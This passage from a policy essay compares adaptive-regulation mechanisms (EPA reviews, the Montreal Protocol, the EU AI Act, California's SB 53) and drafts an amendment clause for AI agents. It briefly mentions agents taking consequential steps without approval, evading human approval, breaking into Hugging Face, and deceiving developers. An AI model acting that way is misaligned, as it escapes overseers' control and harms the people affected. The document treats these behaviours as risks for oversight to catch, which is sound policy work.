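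It also matters who has to ask for the renewal. Drug companies and internet providers had money at stake and got their renewals. The assault weapons ban mainly protected people who did not know they were at risk, and it lapsed. Section 702 shows that even a powerful supporter can fail to get a renewal, but job applicants are in a far weaker position than intelligence agencies. Few of them would know that a restriction on screeners was about to end, while a supplier will certainly know when its certificate expires. The supplier's renewal fee could pay for the test, as drug fees pay for reviewers. Ordinary public funds should pay for enforcing the restriction, and the regulator's power to enforce it should have no expiry date.

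## Scheduled review and the power to amend

A sunset clause makes a legislature choose between renewing a law and letting it expire. Adaptive regulation allows smaller corrections while the law stays in force. Its drafters plan from the start how officials will monitor, review and amend each rule. With a rule on autonomous agents, officials might collect reports of agents that acted without approval, compare the number with an indicator in the statute, and amend the rule if it no longer fits.

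The cycle works only if all four steps do. If each step has an independent 80% chance of happening on time, the whole cycle has only a 41% chance of finishing on time (0.8⁴).

### Few agencies plan to learn

Several American presidents, starting with Jimmy Carter in 1978, ordered federal agencies to review their old rules. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) looks for the results in 32 federal initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment. Five of them had both a prior commitment to re-examine a rule and an organised effort to gather new evidence for that purpose.

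More than half failed a simpler test of whether the initiative had really happened and had changed rules of any substance. Six were policies that promised a review every two, three or five years, but McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had carried one out. Other initiatives were only partly carried out. The highway safety agency, for example, published studies of how well its rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used one to adjust a rule.

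The five that qualified cover air quality, aircraft safety, the safety of drugs already on sale, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. In all five, the people who assess the evidence work separately from the people who decide on the rule. Aviation got this separation after cargo doors on some DC-10s failed in flight in 1974. Critics accused the manufacturer, the Federal Aviation Administration and the White House of resisting the accident investigators' advice, and the next year Congress made the investigators independent. Their agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, has since made more than 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and the authorities have adopted over 80% of them.

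No agency had pushed enthusiastically for a programme of this kind. Officials said that their budgets barely covered new rules, and that changing course makes an agency look weak. It can also seem unfair to make a company comply with a rule that may soon be relaxed. These worries are reasonable, but a rule that looks permanent discourages research, because nobody has much reason to pay for work on a question that appears closed. If a review is scheduled, researchers and their funders know that somebody will use the answer. That matters for debiasing and interpretability, where the law depends on research that is not yet finished.

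### Air quality standards every five years

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to complete a "thorough review" of its national air quality standards every five years and to revise them where appropriate. Agency staff summarise the science. An independent committee checks the summary and recommends changes about a year before the deadline. The EPA administrator makes the decision and must explain any important departure from the committee's advice.

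Scheduled review can work well. The EPA first regulated visible smoke, then particles smaller than 10 micrometres, then particles smaller than 2.5, as studies linked the smaller ones most strongly to disease. Congress added money for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues doubt that the EPA would have redefined the problem so readily without scheduled reviews.

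A schedule can't make the scientists agree, though. In 2020 the committee split, and the EPA administrator kept the yearly limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. By 2024 there were new studies, the committee unanimously wanted a lower limit, and a new administrator cut it to 9. Then the presidency changed hands again, and the EPA asked a court to strike down its own rule. Along with industry groups, it argued that the agency could not revise a standard between the five-yearly reviews without first doing a thorough review.

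In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused to make the agency study everything again before revising a standard early, because doing so "could delay but not improve the result". The court held that the Clean Air Act requires a review at least every five years and separately lets the agency revise a standard sooner.

According to Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, the ruling confirms that the EPA can act faster when new science appears. But a Bracewell lawyer (2026) pointed out that it also helps the current EPA, which had wanted to reconsider the limit and now knows it can do so without a thorough review. The agency would still have to protect public health with a margin of safety and give reasons that hold up in court. Business groups and 25 states have asked the Supreme Court to review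 the decision, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026).

Most of the other reviews are late. The dates below come from Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's summary from April.

| Pollutant | Last review | Year the EPA set the current limit |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 2011 | 1971 |
| Lead | 2016 | 2008 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2018 | 2010 |
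| Sulphur dioxide | 2019 | 2010 |
| Ozone | 2020 | 2015 |

A review deadline does little when everyone who could enforce it prefers to wait. Citizens can sue to force an overdue review, and environmental groups used to do so. Jenner & Block found no such suits pending, because the groups expect to dislike the current EPA's decisions. *Major EPA air rule kicked to Trump's successor* (Guillén, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency and environmental groups even agreed to postpone an air decision that a court had ordered the agency to make by November 2028.

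Amending the number isn't always enough either. The EPA set the new particle limit in 2024 and then had two years to identify the areas that exceed it, the step that leads to local controls. It missed that deadline, and health and environmental groups sued in April 2026.

### Controls first, remaining risk later

Between 1970 and 1990 the EPA regulated only seven toxic air pollutants, largely because it had to settle how dangerous each one was before it could act. In 1990 Congress reversed the order. The EPA first had to set a standard requiring large plants to match the cleanest plants in their industry, whatever risk remained. Within eight years of setting that standard, it had to assess that risk.

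The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk* (2022) explains how the agency judges cancer risk at the second stage. The EPA estimates the risk to the most exposed person. If that risk is at most one in a million, no further action is needed. If it is 100 in a million or more, the EPA generally treats it as unacceptable. Between those levels, the agency weighs costs and technical feasibility. At least every eight years, it also conducts a separate technology review to check whether better controls have become available.

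This order suits a problem with unfinished research, because the first stage requires only what somebody already does. A law could require every developer of autonomous agents to adopt the best safeguards now in use, such as isolated networks and a separate password for each task, without waiting for interpretability research to succeed. But it could not copy the Clean Air Act's formula, which uses the average of the best five plants in an industry with fewer than 30. If there are only five frontier developers, that is the industry average, so the regulator would have to base the standard on the single best developer instead.

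If the best developer's safeguards are poor, people depend on the second stage, the review of remaining risk, and in air law those reviews have often been late. The EPA completed its first in March 2005, when 19 others were already past the eight-year mark, according to GAO. By November 2021, reviews were overdue for 93 of 169 industries, almost half of them by more than five years. The agency had started work on 28 of the 93, in 25 cases because of a court order, a legal settlement or the inspector general.

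The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* finds that the agency missed 84% of more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines, by an average of 4.3 years. The institute campaigns for less regulation, but the inspector general's figures support the same conclusion.

Even a review that starts promptly is slow. According to the EPA's breakdown, a combined risk and technology review takes 34 to 74 months from the start of the work to the final rule. If an AI regulator took that long to revise a compute threshold, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a dangerous ability threefold each year, the right threshold would fall by a factor of about 22 during a 34-month review and nearly 900 during a 74-month review.

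Under the toxics rule, the EPA reviewed the remaining risk from ethylene oxide, a gas companies use to sterilise medical equipment, in 2006. Ten years later, its scientists concluded that the gas causes cancer at much lower doses than they had thought, but this did not quickly change the rules. The Intercept (2021) reported that the inspector general found the agency had yet to use its new figures in the reviews of many industries that emit the gas.

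In 2024 the EPA did a second risk review of sterilising plants and tightened their limits. It conceded that the Act required only one such review but argued that nothing prevented another, according to Harvard EELP's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026). Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* reports that the next administration gave 41 facilities two extra years to comply. In March 2026 the EPA proposed to withdraw the risk-based limits, arguing that the Act allows only one risk review and that the agency had done it in 2006. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, replied that the Act permits and even requires further reviews.

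Congress could have prevented this argument. Its clause on air quality standards lets the EPA act "earlier or more frequently than required", and the judges in the particle case relied on those words, but the clause on toxic risk has no similar wording. An AI law that schedules a review should also let the regulator act earlier or more often than the schedule requires.

### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits

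The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. To add a new chemical, governments have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. To change the timetable for a chemical already on the list, they can use a faster procedure called an adjustment:

1. A government proposes the change, and the treaty's secretariat circulates it at least six months before a meeting of the parties.
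2. Expert panels report on the science and on whether substitutes exist. The parties must assess their controls against this kind of evidence at least every four years.
3. The parties try to agree unanimously. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. Six months after the official notice, the new timetable binds every party, including any that voted against it.

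In 1990 the parties agreed to end the production and use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by 2000. In November 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to January 1996, and this adjustment took effect ten months later, in September 1993. Adding a family of refrigerants called HFCs required an amendment, which took longer. Governments agreed to it in October 2016, it entered into force in 2019, and the United States ratified it only in 2022.

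The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises on substitutes, and governments make the decisions. Many of the panel's members have worked in the industries that use the chemicals. This creates a risk of bias, but it also means they know whether a substitute works in a real refrigerator. Governments have used the panel's advice to exempt essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, until substitutes were ready. This let them set an early phase-out date without first solving every hard case.

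CFCs were relatively easy to regulate because a few large companies made them, several of those companies expected to sell the substitutes, and the limits were set in tonnes. An AI panel could identify fairly reliably which safeguards developers already use, but would have more trouble judging whether an interpretability method works. Still, the Montreal Protocol's division between adjustments and amendments is worth copying. A regulator could quickly tighten a numerical limit for agents the law already covers, while extending the law to a new kind of system would need a vote in parliament.

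### What European officials can change

European digital laws contain plenty of review clauses. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, compared eight of them, adopted between 2022 and 2024, against 14 criteria for how well a law can adapt. Some of the results were:

| Feature | Laws that have it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Officials must collect some data on the law's effects | About six |
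| Companies must report in a form that computers can process | Two |
| The law defines concrete indicators | Two |
| Officials monitor some companies continuously | One |
| Somebody other than the Commission can start a change | None |

The AI Act is one of the two laws with indicators. But Schrepel objects that most of the eight laws use phrases such as "where appropriate", which let the Commission finish a review without proposing anything. He wants national authorities and technical bodies to be able to start a review when a measurement crosses a set level.

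His criteria measure what the texts provide for, not what officials do. American air law has a fixed review cycle, an independent science committee and a right for citizens to sue, yet its reviews are years late. A European law with a perfect score could fail in the same way if the Commission had too few staff.

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider once a year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing, and to carry out broader reviews every four years. The Commission judges whether an amendment is necessary, and most amendments must then pass Parliament and the Council like any other law.

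The Commission can amend some parts of the Act itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if the use belongs to an area already there, such as employment, and is at least as risky as the listed uses. It can remove a use only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and the removal does not lower the overall level of protection. It can also update the compute threshold for general-purpose models.

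The EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the "non-essential" elements of a law. This protects voters from officials rewriting a statute, but it also means that delegated acts cannot change some of the most important wording. If debiasing succeeded, for example, the Commission could not use a delegated act to replace the "appropriate" measures in Article 10 with a two-point limit for applicant screeners.

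*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how evidence is supposed to reach the Commission. Companies learn what the rules mean in practice by trying to comply. National authorities learn from inspections and from regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision. The AI Office, a board of national representatives and an advisory forum then pass on what they have learned.

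One weakness is that the AI Office, which gathers much of the evidence, is part of the Commission, which makes the decisions. All five of the American programmes that McCray and colleagues admired kept evidence-gathering separate from decision-making. The Act does provide for an outside panel of 60 experts with no ties to AI providers. The panel can alert the AI Office to serious risks (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*), but it cannot change a rule.

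Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, is more optimistic about the Act than Schrepel. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI and did not address general-purpose models. Campaigners pointed this out that August, member governments began to work on it in November, and by the end of 2023 negotiators had agreed on separate duties for such models. Schrepel treats the same episode as evidence that legislators can't predict AI. Both readings seem right, but legislators made this correction while the bill was still being negotiated. For changes after adoption, Uuk relies mainly on the code of practice for general-purpose models, which officials can update without reopening the Act. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

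The EU has since shown that it can amend the Act quickly, by postponing the high-risk duties within about eight months of the Commission's proposal. Critics had warned that revising the Act under American pressure could weaken its protections, according to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026). The delay responded to a real problem, missing standards, so it was not simply deregulation. But nobody had to show that applicants would be no worse off. If a law demanded the same evidence for weakening a rule as for strengthening it, it would be easier to tell whether an amendment reflected learning or deregulation.

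Companies complain instead that they can't plan around rules that keep changing. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues answer that some uncertainty is useful, because companies and officials need room to work out what an abstract duty means for real software. If the EU fixed every detail too early, it would stop learning. That is a fair defence of vague wording in the first years, but it is less convincing for a supplier that has just rebuilt its screener to meet one limit and hears that another is coming. A statute can help by stating which numbers may change, how far, and with how much notice.

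### California's yearly advice

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The first advice is due by 1 January 2027. Among other things, the department must consider whether a developer could tell, before training a model, that the law would apply.

The department cannot change a definition itself. If it recommended a lower compute threshold this month, legislators might pass a bill by September, and the bill would normally take effect in January 2028. That is much faster than the EPA's process, but only if legislators act on the recommendation the first time.

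Other duties in the law supply evidence for these decisions:

- Large developers publish their safety frameworks, review them at least once a year, and publish any significant change with their reasons within 30 days.
- Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
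- Large developers regularly send the same office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

Published frameworks let officials compare companies. If four developers isolate an agent from the internet during tests and a fifth does not, the department can ask why. The reports on internal use show what happens before a release, which outsiders otherwise rarely learn.

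In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment points out that much still depends on how California implements the law, including how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort urgent incident reports from routine ones. It wants the state to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The definition of an incident may be the weakest part. It covers a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and deceiving the developer if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so a similar break-in might not have to be reported. An AI law should require reports of near misses too. Aviation investigators study them as well as crashes, because near misses are more common and reveal many of the same faults.

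### Should adaptive rules be the normal choice?

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (Wiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should regulate new technologies adaptively unless they have a reason not to. Regulators start with little information about a new technology, which then keeps changing, so a rule based on one early judgement will probably become wrong. Planned updates let regulators correct the rule as they learn.

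They single out two complications. The first is that a technology may have a small chance of an extreme outcome. They recommend that regulators specify that outcome in advance and work through scenarios, since a government can't wait to learn from a catastrophe. The second is that people may react to a rule by evading it or campaigning against it, so regulators should prepare to cope with some harm as well as try to prevent it.

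The argument is convincing for the applicant screener. The screener's results are countable, its mistakes are mostly reversible, and regulators can later tighten a limit that proves too loose. For the agent, the argument holds only if the starting rule is strict, because the first serious error may be irreversible. The American record suggests that a promise to review achieves little without staff, money and somebody willing to enforce the review date. A government that can't provide these should write the rule as though it will never be amended.

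### An amendment clause for agents

The earlier clause for agents requires a person to approve each consequential step until the regulator certifies an interpretability method. It does not say what happens if agents start finding ways round the approval. An amendment clause could deal with this:

A developer shall report to the Safety Board within 72 hours each time one of its agents takes a consequential step without approval, whether or not anybody is harmed.

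2. If the Board counts three such steps by one developer's agents in a quarter, or one that causes serious harm, the regulator shall within 30 days tighten that developer's conditions under Schedule 1, or publish its reasons for leaving them unchanged.

3. The regulator may relax a condition only after the Board has published evidence, which a second team has reproduced, that doing so will not make unapproved steps more likely.

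4. A tightening takes effect at once. The regulator shall then hear objections, and within six months shall confirm, change or withdraw it. If the regulator does not decide by then, the tightening continues and the developer may ask a court to order a decision."

Schedule 1 would list what the regulator can change, such as which steps count as consequential and which computer systems an agent may reach. American judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of what a statute allows it to do, so a vague power to "update" the rules could fail in court. The judges in the particle case upheld the EPA's revision because the Clean Air Act plainly authorised it. The Safety Board would be separate from the regulator, as accident investigators are in aviation.

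The number of unapproved steps that triggers a tightening needs to be chosen carefully. As an invented example, suppose these steps happen independently, averaging one a quarter when the safeguards work and four a quarter when they have begun to fail.

| Reports needed in a quarter | Chance of an alarm when safeguards work | Chance of an alarm when they are failing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 91% |
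| 3 | 8% | 76% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 37% |

With a threshold of three reports, the regulator would notice failing safeguards after about four months on average. But if the developer reported only half of the unapproved steps, the chance of an alarm in any quarter would fall from 76% to 32%. A rule that punishes companies for what they report encourages them to report less. The penalty for hiding a step therefore has to be much more severe than a tightening, and the Board should look for unreported steps itself.

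The clause will also cause needless restrictions. At 8% a quarter, a developer with good safeguards would face a false alarm about once every three years. If a tightening costs it $200 million a year in lost business, the total depends mainly on how quickly the regulator corrects the mistake:

| Time taken to lift a mistaken tightening | Share of the time under a needless restriction | Average cost per year |
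|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | $28 million |
| 1 year | 24% | $49 million |
| 3 years | 49% | $98 million |

This is why the clause gives the regulator six months to reconsider. Requiring evidence before a condition can be relaxed makes the long delays in the table more likely, and some useless conditions will survive because nobody has paid for the studies needed to remove them. The developer has a strong reason to pay for these studies, but the Board should run them.

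A hostile government could still defeat the clause by not funding the Board, since nobody would then count the reports. A levy on developers would help, though the statute should set the rate so that developers can't bargain over it. The statute could also let the Board and state attorneys general sue when the regulator misses the 30-day limit. Air law relied heavily on private groups to sue over late reviews, and those groups stopped suing when they no longer wanted the result.

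Tightening limits quickly is harder to justify for the hiring screener. A mistaken restriction sends applicants back to human readers, who have biases of their own. If a flawed limit stays in place for a few extra months, the employer can partly repair the damage by reconsidering the people it rejected. A yearly review with normal public consultation would be enough.

Even under the agent clause, it takes four months to notice a problem and another month to act. In that time, an agent that takes a million actions a day would take about 150 million. The conditions in force on the first day therefore have to be strict enough to prevent irreversible damage without any amendment.
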